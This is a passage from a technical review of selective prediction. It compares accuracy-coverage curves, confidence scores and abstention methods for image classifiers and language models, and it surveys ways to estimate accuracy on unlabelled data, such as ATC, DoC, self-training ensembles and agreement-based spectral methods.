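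They suspect that networks like EfficientNet put too much probability on unlikely classes because of training methods that soften the labels, for instance by labeling an image as 90 percent cat. Galil and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Recalibration tended to improve the ranking of errors when it made the probabilities more extreme and to worsen that ranking when it made them less extreme.

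After Cattelan and Silva's tuning, ranking their classifiers by coverage at a required accuracy or by AURC gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Crossings between curves therefore matter much less for ImageNet classifiers with well-chosen scores than the 2023 comparison suggested. This may not hold for the small gene-expression problems, where the classifiers were very different algorithms trained on little data.

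### Language models

The curves of language models can also differ far more than their accuracy. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) gives the selective accuracy of several models at different coverages:

| Model | All questions | Most confident 30% | Most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 92.7% | 98.7% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.4% | 96.8% | – |
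| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.3% | 55.1% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 60.3% | – | 81.1% |

Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same accuracy at full coverage but differ by 1.9 points at 30 percent coverage. DeepSeek-R1 is 25 points more accurate than the tiny Gemma model at full coverage, but has fallen behind it by 50 percent coverage, where DeepSeek-R1's accuracy is 71.0 percent and Gemma's is 72.9 percent. The paper describes Gemma's rise as an artefact of its low starting accuracy.

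DeepSeek-R1's confidence score is informative, but higher scores go with lower accuracy. Based on the table, withholding its *most* confident 30 percent of answers would raise its accuracy to about 98 percent. Such a complete reversal could come from how the study obtained or recorded the scores, which is worth checking before drawing conclusions about the model.

Most studies in this area compare confidence scores instead of models. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question, grouped the answers that had the same meaning and computed the entropy over the groups. They judged confidence scores partly by the area under the "rejection accuracy" curve, another name for the accuracy-coverage curve.

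Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, with 400 test questions in each. Semantic entropy had the best average area. Its average failure AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and question set was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treats different wordings as different answers and 0.698 for P(True), the probability the model gives when asked whether its own answer is true. They didn't report standard errors for these averages because they considered consistency across datasets better evidence.

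In one comparison, which used 150 factual claims extracted from biographies written by GPT-4, the curves cross. A version of semantic entropy gave higher accuracy until 20 percent of the claims were rejected, after which P(True) was slightly better. At that point 120 claims remain, so one claim changes the accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. The claims also concern only 21 people, and errors about the same person may be correlated, so the crossing could easily be due to chance.

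*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) repeated the main comparison for a Falcon model with 7 billion parameters. The areas under the accuracy-coverage curve, where higher is better, were:

| Questions | Semantic entropy | Entropy over wordings |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.549 | 0.522 |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia passages) | 0.251 | 0.257 |
| NQ (Google searches) | 0.369 | 0.348 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.279 | 0.290 |
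| BioASQ (life sciences) | 0.499 | 0.406 |

Each area has a standard deviation of 0.03 or 0.04, and only the BioASQ difference is clearly larger than that. The other differences might still be real, because both scores rank answers to the same questions and much of the variation may be common to both. Only paired differences could show whether they are.

*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) reports paired differences for models that take images and sound as well as text. A new score beat a simple check of agreement between sampled answers on visual questions and lost to it on audio questions, and both differences were significant. The average difference over all question types was close to zero, so reporting only that average would have hidden both results.

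The size of an advantage can also depend heavily on the subject of the questions. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy on a small Llama model had an E-AURC of 0.045 on trivia, compared with 0.194 for the likelihood of the answer's wording. On medical questions, the values were 0.210 and 0.225, so the advantage nearly disappeared.

### The best of several curves

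With several curves on one plot, the upper edge, made by taking the highest curve at each coverage, is too optimistic an estimate of what a combination of the models could achieve. For A and B, this edge has an average selective accuracy of 0.945, higher than either model's own. Someone who knows the coverage in advance can pick the better model for it, but the highest of several estimates is often high partly by luck. Suppose five models all have a true selective accuracy of 95 percent at some coverage, and each estimate comes from 200 answers. If their errors were independent, the highest estimate would average about 96.8 percent.

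The overstatement can be much larger for a system that switches between models case by case. If A and B rank their ten cases in the same order, at least one of them is right on nine cases, while A alone is right on eight. To get all nine right, the system has to send case 5 to B and cases 8 and 10 to A. A alone gets two of those three right, so a single wrong choice among them removes the gain.

Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) measured both problems in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*. They trained five copies of a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on the same 400 geometry problems, changing only the random seed. Each copy answered each of 240 test problems 16 times. Their "reliability coverage" is the share of problems that a model solves with at least a given probability, so it does not involve withholding answers. At a probability of 0.10, a problem counted toward a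 copy's coverage if at least two of its 16 answers were right.

An oracle that picks the best copy for each problem covered 11.3 percentage points more problems than the best single copy. To see how much of this was luck, Cakiroglu and colleagues pooled the 80 answers to each problem and randomly split them into five groups of 16. These groups differed only by chance, but an oracle choosing among them still gained 9.6 points on average. When the researchers chose the best copy for each problem using eight of each copy's answers and scored it on the other eight, the gain was only 2.0 points.

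This doesn't prove that the copies were interchangeable, because in simulations the tests detected a true advantage of about 5 points only half the time.

The second problem is choosing the right copy without seeing the answers. If the oracle's advantage is $L$, the copies disagree on a fraction $D$ of problems, and the router (the program that chooses a copy) picks a failing one on a fraction $e$ of those, then

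$$\text{gain over the best single copy} = L - D\,e.$$

Here $D$ was 23.3 percent, so a router had to choose correctly on more than 51.8 percent of the disputed problems to beat the best copy. The best of three routers that read the problem's text chose correctly on 58.9 percent. It gained 1.7 points over the best copy, with an interval that included zero.

Using models with real specialties did not guarantee a gain either. Two models trained longer, each on a different dataset, had an oracle advantage of 5.4 points, clearly more than the 3.2 expected by chance. Sending each problem to the model trained on its dataset still gained nothing at a probability of 0.10. At 0.70, where the models' strengths differed more, it gained 1.9 points, with an interval from 0 to 4.0.

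The study ran 156 tests on the lightly trained models, and about eight would have p-values below 0.05 by chance alone. Four remained significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false findings, and none of those four involved copies that differed only in their seed.

The upper edge of several accuracy-coverage curves is found by choosing the most accurate model at each coverage rather than for each problem, so luck should inflate it less. The remedy is still to choose the models on one part of the data and measure the combination on another.

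### Models that abstain by themselves

Some language models learn to reply "I don't know" during training. Such a model has no threshold for the user to move, so it gives one point instead of a curve. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give an example of two such models. One answers 5 percent of questions with 99 percent accuracy, and the other answers 80 percent with 90 percent accuracy. The first gives fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. We can't tell which is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99 percent accuracy if it answered only the 5 percent of questions it was most confident about.

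Single points from two models' curves are easy to compare only when one model both answers more questions and gets a larger share of them right. The abstention rate alone is even less informative, because it depends on the prompt's wording. Moon told language models to answer only if they were more than 75 percent likely to be right. Adding a line that restricted replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the required probability from 50 to 90 percent changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

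Zhang and colleagues therefore compare models at matched coverage. They measure the share of questions that the abstaining model answers, set an ordinary model's threshold so that it answers the same share, and compare the error rates. For example, an abstaining model that answers seven of ten cases and gets six right matches model A at 70 percent coverage and does worse than model B. Setting the threshold requires only the confidence scores of the test cases, not their labels.

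At matched coverage $c$, an abstaining model can have a lower error rate for two reasons. It may answer better than the model it came from, or it may be better at picking which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate the two:

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the number of wrong answers that training corrected, minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

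Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, the model withholds 30 questions, 22 of which the original got wrong. Among the other 70, it corrects five old errors and makes one new one. It now has $40 - 22 - 5 + 1 = 14$ errors in 70 answers, or 20 percent. If the original model used a threshold to withhold 30 questions, and also got 22 of those wrong, it would have 18 errors in 70 answers, or 25.7 percent. The two models are equally good at abstaining, so the whole difference comes from the trained model's better answers.

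That is roughly what the study found for TruthRL, a method that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives abstentions a value in between. The tests used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. On average, the original model got 84.3 percent of the questions TruthRL declined to answer wrong, compared with 84.6 percent of the questions withheld when the original model used semantic entropy with a threshold. TruthRL's advantage came from $G_{\text{ans}}$, which averaged 5.1 percentage points.

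Zhang and colleagues then trained the same models only to answer correctly and added a threshold afterwards. The confidence score came from a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. The average error rates at matched coverage were:

| Abstention method | Abstention-trained | Original model with threshold | Accuracy-trained model with threshold |
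|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning trains a model on examples marked as beyond its knowledge, and UCPO is a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts its reward for abstaining. We can compare error rates only within a row, because the coverages differ from row to row.

The simple combination clearly beats R-Tuning and UCPO on average. Its lead over TruthRL is less secure. The lead averages 1.5 points over three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, but it comes from one reasoning model, where it was 5 points. TruthRL was slightly better on the other two models. The combination also has the advantage of letting users choose the coverage. The three versions of TruthRL differed by less than 5 points of coverage in eight of the nine pairs of model and question set, so even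 retraining TruthRL with a different reward usually changed its coverage very little.

### The score on withheld cases

Comparing classifiers at matched coverage doesn't show how good their withheld predictions would have been, which matters if someone might use those predictions later. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, imagine a company whose free image classifier abstains on some inputs while its paid version answers everything. A customer who has tried only the free versions of two such products wants to know which paid version is better.

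"Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers" defines the counterfactual score as the expected score of a classifier if it could not abstain. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, this is accuracy at full coverage, the last point of the curve. It is hard to estimate from the answered cases alone, because those are usually easier than the rest.

Suppose 60 percent of cases are easy and 40 percent are hard. A classifier answers 90 percent of the easy cases, with 95 percent accuracy, and 25 percent of the hard ones, with 60 percent accuracy. Its coverage is 64 percent and its selective accuracy is 89.5 percent. But its counterfactual accuracy is $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.6$, or 81 percent, because this measure applies its accuracy on the few hard cases it answered to all the hard cases.

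In general, let $\mu_0(x)$ be the expected score on answered cases with input $x$. The counterfactual score is the average of $\mu_0(x)$ over all inputs, answered or not, under two assumptions:

- **Missing at random.** Among cases with the same input, the decision to abstain has nothing to do with the score the prediction would have had. Choe and colleagues prove that this holds if the test data are independent of the training data, because the classifier then decides without any knowledge of the true label beyond what the input reveals.
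- **Positivity.** The classifier has at least some small chance of answering every input.

The second assumption rules out most of the classifiers in this field. A classifier with a fixed threshold always withholds its answers on the same cases, so the data can't show how it would have done on them. If the classifier in the example never answered a hard case, its counterfactual accuracy could be anything from 57 to 97 percent. Choe and colleagues suggest that safety-critical uses may need a policy that requires classifiers to answer a random selection of the cases they would otherwise withhold. But if a classifier answers only one hard case in a hundred, each answer represents a hundred cases and the estimate will be very noisy.

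To estimate the score, they use a doubly robust method from causal inference. It fits one model for the score, $\hat\mu_0(x)$, and another for the probability of abstaining, $\hat\pi(x)$. It then averages

$$\hat\mu_0(x_i) + \frac{1 - R_i}{1 - \hat\pi(x_i)}\,\big(S_i - \hat\mu_0(x_i)\big)$$

over all test cases, where $R_i$ is 1 if the classifier abstained and $S_i$ is the score of its prediction. For withheld cases, the second term is zero, so the unseen score is not needed. For answered cases, it corrects the fitted score by the error observed, with more weight on cases that the classifier rarely answers. The average approaches the true value with enough data if either of the two fitted models is right. To compare two classifiers, we subtract one classifier's estimate from the other's on the same cases.

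Language models raise a further difficulty because the proof treats the hidden prediction as fixed once the input is known. A language model that samples its reasoning may answer a question in one run and abstain in the next, which helps with positivity. But a poor chain of reasoning could make the model both more likely to abstain and more likely to be wrong. Its predictions would then be more accurate in the runs where it answered than in those where it abstained, even on the same question, and the estimate would be too high.

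## Estimating the curve from confidence scores when labels are missing

A hospital that starts using a classifier may have thousands of new cases and no true labels for them. It can still calculate coverage at any threshold by counting the scores above it. If 620 of 1,000 new scans score above 0.9, coverage at that threshold is 62 percent. Selective accuracy depends on the true diagnoses, so the hospital has to estimate it.

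### Why every estimate needs an assumption

If nothing is assumed about the missing labels, a method that uses only the inputs, predictions and confidence scores cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 in its estimate of selective accuracy, at any coverage. The predictions could all be right, which makes the true selective accuracy 1, or all wrong, which makes it 0. The method gives the same estimate $\hat a$ in both cases because the data it uses are the same. The two possible errors, $1-\hat a$ and $\hat a$, add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more.

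Rankings of models have the same problem, because where two models disagree, the true labels could always match the first model's predictions or always match the second's.

Labelled cases from elsewhere (the source) help only if we assume something about how the new cases (the target) differ from them. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that perfect knowledge of the source and of the target's inputs is not enough to determine every classifier's accuracy on the target. The assumptions must also determine the probability of each label for each target input.

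Two common assumptions are covariate shift and label shift. Under covariate shift, some inputs become more or less frequent, but each input keeps the same label probabilities. Under label shift, some classes become more or less frequent, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

Suppose a classifier calls a patient sick whenever a scan is positive. At the first hospital, half the patients are sick, and the scan is right for 80 percent of the sick and 80 percent of the healthy. At a second hospital, only 32 percent of scans are positive. Under covariate shift, 80 percent of the positive calls are still right. Under label shift, 20 percent of the patients must be sick, since $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$, so 50 percent of the positive calls and 94 percent of the negative calls are right.

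Overall accuracy is 80 percent either way. But if the classifier is more confident in its positive predictions, selective accuracy at 32 percent coverage is either 80 or 50 percent, and we can't tell which from the unlabelled scans.

Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two overlapping bell curves. They state that the two assumptions imply different error rates for every classifier, with the same assumption always giving the higher rate. This can't be right, because the error rates of "always predict class 0" and "always predict class 1" add up to 1 under either assumption, so whichever assumption gives the higher rate for one classifier gives the lower rate for the other. The proof has a sign error in its last term. The general conclusion still holds, because the two assumptions imply different error rates for most classifiers.

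### Averaging the confidence of the accepted cases

The simplest estimate of selective accuracy is the mean confidence of the accepted cases:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{m(\theta)} \sum_{i:\, s_i \ge \theta} s_i.$$

The model accepts or rejects a case based only on its score, so if the scores are calibrated, the expected number of right answers among the accepted cases is the sum of their scores. Dividing this sum by $m(\theta)$ therefore gives an accuracy estimate that is correct on average at every threshold. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) uses such sums to estimate how many objects above a threshold truly belong to a class.

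Suppose model A's ten confidences are 0.98, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.54. Some points on its two curves are:

| Coverage | Mean confidence | Actual selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| 40% | 0.940 | 1.000 |
| 50% | 0.922 | 0.800 |
| 80% | 0.858 | 0.875 |
| 100% | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Over all ten coverages, the estimated curve averages 0.903 and the actual one 0.894. But the estimated curve doesn't show the dip at 50 percent coverage. Cases are accepted in descending order of confidence, so mean confidence can never rise as coverage grows, and the estimated curve can't fall and then recover. Even for DeepSeek-R1, whose most confident answers were its least accurate, the estimated curve would have made withholding look useful.

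Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, also derive an interval for the accuracy on a batch of cases. If each prediction is right independently with probability $s_i$, the accuracy on $m$ cases has variance $\sum s_i(1-s_i)/m^2$. The standard deviation is 0.12 for A's ten cases and would be 0.012 for 1,000 cases with the same mix of scores. The interval accounts only for chance variation, so a large batch with badly calibrated scores gives a narrow interval around the wrong accuracy.

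An accuracy-coverage curve estimated from confidence scores can be wrong even if mean confidence equals overall accuracy. Suppose half of a model's predictions are for common classes, with a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and half are for rare classes, with a confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.80. At full coverage, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85. At 50 percent coverage, the model keeps only the common-class predictions, so the estimated accuracy is 0.95 while the true accuracy is 0.90.

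### How the estimate rewards overconfidence

Suppose one model has a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80, and another has 0.85 for both. Ranking by mean confidence puts the first model 10 points ahead, although its accuracy is 5 points lower. The estimated lead is the true lead plus the difference in overconfidence, here $-5 + 15$. If the scores of both models hardly vary and are unrelated to which answers are wrong, the estimated AURCs are 0.05 and 0.15, while the true AURCs average 0.20 and 0.15.

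A developer can produce this effect without changing any predictions. If a two-class model reports a confidence of 0.80 for every case, halving its temperature raises every score to 0.94 but leaves the model's true curve unchanged.

Overconfidence also tends to grow when the data change. In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on one set of images or reviews and tested them on another. For standard networks, mean confidence was usually too high, and it differed from true accuracy by an average of 40 percentage points for handwritten and printed digits and 35 for artificially corrupted photographs.

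Recent language models are better calibrated than that, but not equally so. In one comparison in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), the calibration error of the models' stated confidence was 0.117 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.087 for Qwen3.5 397B and 0.076 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If all of that error were overconfidence, ranking the models by mean confidence instead of accuracy would shift the gap between the two Gemini models by about 4 percentage points in favor of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

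### Recalibrating on labelled source data

Recalibrating each model on labelled source cases before averaging its confidences on the target can reduce the error, but this assumes that a given confidence corresponds to the same accuracy in both places. In tests by Garg and colleagues on satellite images, temperature scaling cut the average error of mean confidence as an estimate of accuracy from 33.5 to 12.8 points. The remaining error is still larger than most differences between competing models.

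Recalibration can also damage the ranking of cases. In the language-model comparison, histogram binning cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's calibration error to 0.004, but its failure AUROC fell from 0.809 to 0.575. We can avoid this by sorting cases by the original score and using the binned values only to estimate accuracy.

If the source data come from a population with different inputs, we can give more weight to the source cases that resemble the target cases. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) recalibrates with such weights. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) extends the approach to source data where only some cases have labels, as when a bank learns about repayment only for the loans it granted. It models the expected loss for each input and averages that loss over the target inputs. Both methods assume covariate shift, so in the scan example they would give 0.8 even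 if the true value were 0.5.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) replaces correctness labels with the model's agreement with itself. The method samples a second answer to each question, records whether it matches the first, and uses isotonic regression to estimate the chance of a match at each confidence score. This measures the model's consistency, which can differ from its accuracy. A model that repeats the same wrong answer to each question would appear perfectly accurate.

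### Fitting a threshold to source accuracy

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method of Garg and colleagues, doesn't need the scores to be probabilities. It has three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled source cases.
2. Find the score $t$ such that the fraction of source cases scoring above $t$ equals that accuracy.
3. Estimate the target accuracy as the fraction of target cases scoring above $t$.

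Model A's ten cases serve as the source. Eight are right and eight score above 0.65, so $t = 0.65$ is a suitable threshold. If ten new cases score 0.97, 0.94, 0.90, 0.84, 0.78, 0.72, 0.58, 0.56, 0.54 and 0.52, six are above the threshold, so the estimated accuracy is 0.60.

A related method, difference of confidences (DoC), estimates target accuracy by subtracting the fall in mean confidence from the source accuracy. Mean confidence falls from 0.80 on the source to 0.735 on the target, so DoC gives $0.80 - 0.065 = 0.735$. Both methods fit the source perfectly, but their estimates for the target differ by more than 13 points.

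ATC counts every case above $t$ as right and every case below it as wrong. The total is correct if there are as many wrong answers above $t$ as right answers below it. A's source data has one of each, at ranks 5 and 10. ATC assumes that the two counts are also equal on the target data.

Maaz, Qiao and colleagues prove in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* that the ATC estimate depends only on the order of the scores. Making every confidence more extreme therefore doesn't change the estimate, as long as the order stays the same. The estimate can still be too high if the model's accuracy drops on the target data but its scores don't.

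Garg and colleagues tested the methods on image and text classifiers under many kinds of shift. The table gives some average errors, in percentage points, for one type of image network. The last three columns use scores recalibrated by temperature scaling. Living-17 contains photographs of living things in 17 broad classes.

| Target data | Mean confidence, raw | Mean confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
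| ImageNet, natural shifts | 18.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 24.6 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 33.5 | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Living-17, same kinds as in training | 18.3 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new kinds | 35.7 | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |

ATC had the lowest error in each row, but was still 11 points off when the target contained kinds of animal that were not in the training data. Recalibration didn't always help. On the corrupted ImageNet photographs, temperature scaling raised ATC's error from 2.6 points to 4.9.

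### Where these methods stand in 2025 and 2026

Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, tested the three methods on chest X-rays from three collections. They trained classifiers for three conditions on each collection and estimated each classifier's accuracy on all three collections. The estimates were off by an average of 0.7 points on new images from the same collection and about 5 points on images from the others. Temperature scaling brought no conclusive improvement.

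They also fitted separate ATC thresholds for positive and negative predictions to estimate accuracy within each group. This version did best overall on the real shifts. But when they varied the share of patients with fluid around the lungs from 5 to 95 percent, every method performed poorly, especially at estimating the accuracy of positive predictions. The same kind of change accounts for the difference between 0.8 and 0.5 in the scan example.

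Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, extend the idea to any number of classes. They fit a separate temperature, offset or threshold for each predicted class, because networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Their tests covered 197 shifts in two sets of small photographs and in images of skin lesions. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

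| Method | One setting for all classes | One setting per class |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| DoC | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| ATC | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Temperature scaling, then ATC | 4.5 | 2.9 |

Fitted thresholds were still the most accurate of these methods four years after ATC appeared. Even with fitting by class, however, errors remained large when class frequencies changed drastically. When the target contained only the two rarest classes of one photograph dataset, fitting by class lowered the average error over the methods from 27.0 points to 21.7.

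*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) combines confidence with how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes. The combination can flag a problem that mean confidence alone would miss, where a model confidently assigns almost everything to one class. The method also assumes that the true classes in the target data are reasonably spread out.

### Finding errors with an ensemble

Chen, Liu and colleagues try to identify the wrong predictions themselves. They train an ensemble of check models and look for cases where it disagrees with the original model:

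1. Train several check models on the original training data.
2. Mark each target case where their majority vote differs from the original model's prediction.
3. Use the majority vote as a provisional label for each marked case.
4. Train the check models further on the original data and, with a small weight, on the provisional labels.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then estimate accuracy as the fraction of cases left unmarked.

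The fourth step is self-training. If some provisional labels are right, the check models become more accurate on the target data and can find errors they missed before. The provisional labels don't all have to be right, since their main purpose is to keep the check models disagreeing with the original model.

For the theory to hold, the check models must rarely err where the original model is right, mostly disagree with it on marked cases, and either be right or disagree among themselves on its remaining errors. The estimate is too high if the check models make the same mistakes as the original.

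The tests used 59 pairs of training and target datasets, usually with five check models and five rounds. One version started the check models from different random settings. The other trained them to represent source and target cases in similar ways internally. The average errors in estimated accuracy for standard networks are in percentage points, and the last column gives the second version's F1 score for finding individual errors:

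| Target data | Mean confidence | Random starts | Matched representations | F1 for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 40.4 | 16.4 | 2.3 | 0.88 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 35.3 | 14.9 | 2.2 | 0.87 |
| Camera-trap animals | 38.8 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.80 |
| Amazon reviews | 29.0 | 6.5 | 1.8 | 0.43 |

Matching did best except on the camera-trap photographs, where the mix of animals differed from the training data. Choosing the right version therefore requires some knowledge of the shift, which a user without target labels may not have.

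In the last row, the estimated accuracy on Amazon reviews was off by only 1.8 points, yet the method was poor at finding the individual errors. False alarms and missed errors must have largely cancelled out across the whole dataset. They may not cancel among the most confident predictions, so the estimated curve could be wrong at low coverage even when the overall accuracy is nearly right.

Roschewitz (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, objects that such methods need a new ensemble for every test set and are no use to someone who has only the finished model. The 2025 and 2026 benchmarks of Flühmann, Li and their colleagues focus on estimates from the model's own outputs. A simpler related method uses the rate of agreement between separately trained models as an estimate of accuracy, without self-training.

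### From one estimate to a whole curve

With the ensemble method, we can draw the curve directly by plotting the share of accepted cases that are unmarked at each threshold. The curve can dip because the marks don't have to follow the order of the scores.

ATC needs more care. If we keep its single threshold $t$, every accepted case counts as right until coverage $c$ reaches the estimated overall accuracy $\hat a$. Beyond that, the estimated accuracy on accepted cases is $\hat a/c$. A perfect ordering would give the same curve, so every model gets an estimated E-AURC of zero, however badly it ranks its errors.

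Fitting a new threshold for each set of accepted cases solves this, much as Flühmann and colleagues do for positive and negative predictions. Suppose we accept the five new cases that score at least 0.78. Six of A's source cases score that high, and five of those are right, so we set the threshold at 0.82, which five of the six exceed. Four of the five new cases exceed 0.82, so the estimated selective accuracy is 0.8, instead of the 1 that the single threshold would give.

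A simpler method is to divide the scores into bands, measure the source accuracy $a_b$ in each band and count the target cases $m_b$ there. The estimate at a threshold on the edge of a band is then

$$\widehat{\text{acc}} = \frac{\sum_b m_b\, a_b}{\sum_b m_b},$$

where the sums run over the accepted bands. Unlike mean confidence, this curve can dip if the source data did. It assumes that accuracy within each band stays the same. Garg and colleagues tested a version of this reweighting at full coverage, and its average error on the corrupted ImageNet photographs was 10.1 points even after temperature scaling.

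An estimate that is good at full coverage can be much worse at the confident end. Let $p_i$ be the true probability that a prediction with score $s_i$ is right. At coverage $c = m/n$, the expected error of mean confidence is

$$\left|\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{accepted}} (s_i - p_i)\right| \le \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{all}} |s_i - p_i|.$$

The last factor is the average calibration error over all cases. For Gemini 3.5 Flash it is 0.076, so the estimate can be off by at most 7.6 points at full coverage but by up to 38 points at 20 percent coverage. The error would reach 38 points only if all the miscalibration were in the most confident fifth of cases. Still, overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel over the whole set, but less so among a few cases with similar scores.

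Labelled source data also contain few errors at high confidence. In the more confident half of Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 predictions, the error rate was 0.16 percent. If a new camera added confident errors on 1 percent of those images, the true selective risk would be about seven times the estimate. The AURC gives the most confident predictions the most weight, so a label-free AURC depends most on the part of the curve where the estimate is least reliable.

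The most useful cases to label are therefore those with the highest confidence scores. If the true selective accuracy is 95 percent, labelling a random sample of 200 cases above the confidence threshold estimates it to within about 3 percentage points.

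## Ranking models by their agreement or with a few labels

A hospital choosing between several classifiers can run them all on the same unlabelled scans and count how often each pair agrees. If two classifiers disagree about whether a patient is sick, one of them must be wrong, and if they agree, they are either both right or both wrong. Under some strong assumptions, the hospital can work out each classifier's accuracy from these counts.

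### How agreement reveals accuracy

Suppose two classifiers choose between two classes, with accuracies $p$ and $q$. Each is equally accurate on both classes, and their errors are independent. They agree with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$, which rearranges to

$$2\cdot\text{agreement} - 1 = (2p-1)(2q-1).$$

The factor $2p-1$ is 0 for a classifier that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. A single pair gives one equation with two unknowns, but three classifiers give three equations with three unknowns. Say the agreements are 0.74 for the first and second classifiers, 0.66 for the first and third, and 0.62 for the second and third. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and for the first classifier

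$$(2p-1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64.$$

So $2p-1$ is 0.8 and $p$ is 0.9. The same steps give 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two.

The square root could also be −0.8. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same agreements, so we have to assume most of the classifiers do better than guessing.

The independence assumption is harder to defend. In this example, it means that the first two classifiers are both wrong on 2 percent of cases. Suppose they learned from similar data and are both wrong on 8 percent instead, with their accuracies still 0.9 and 0.8. They then agree on 0.86 of cases, and the method estimates the three accuracies as about 0.99, 0.87 and 0.66. It counts the shared errors as evidence that the first two classifiers are right, which raises their estimates and lowers the third's.

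The method still ranks the three classifiers correctly, but only because the third was clearly the worst. If the third classifier's true accuracy were 0.85, the method would estimate it at 0.79 and wrongly rank it below the second, which has an estimated accuracy of 0.87 but a true accuracy of 0.80.

### Covariances and logical constraints

The agreement equation also fails when classifiers are better on one class than on the other. If 90 percent of patients are healthy, two classifiers that call everyone healthy always agree, although neither detects anything. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, avoid this by using covariances. They code each answer as 1 or −1, and the covariance between classifiers $i$ and $j$ is then

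$$(1-b^2)(2\pi_i-1)(2\pi_j-1),$$

where $b$ is the share of positive cases minus the share of negative ones, and $\pi$ is the balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracies on the two classes. A classifier that always gives the same answer has zero covariance with every other, so it gets no credit for agreeing. With equally common classes and symmetric errors, this is the agreement equation again.

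Each covariance is a product of one number per classifier, $v_i = \sqrt{1-b^2}\,(2\pi_i-1)$. A matrix with this pattern has rank one, and the method is called spectral because it recovers the numbers $v_i$ from the matrix's leading eigenvector. Adding the classifier's mean output $\mu_i$ then separates its accuracy on positive cases (sensitivity) from its accuracy on negative ones (specificity):

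$$\text{sensitivity} = \tfrac12\Big(1+\mu_i+v_i\sqrt{\tfrac{1-b}{1+b}}\Big), \qquad \text{specificity} = \tfrac12\Big(1-\mu_i+v_i\sqrt{\tfrac{1+b}{1-b}}\Big).$$

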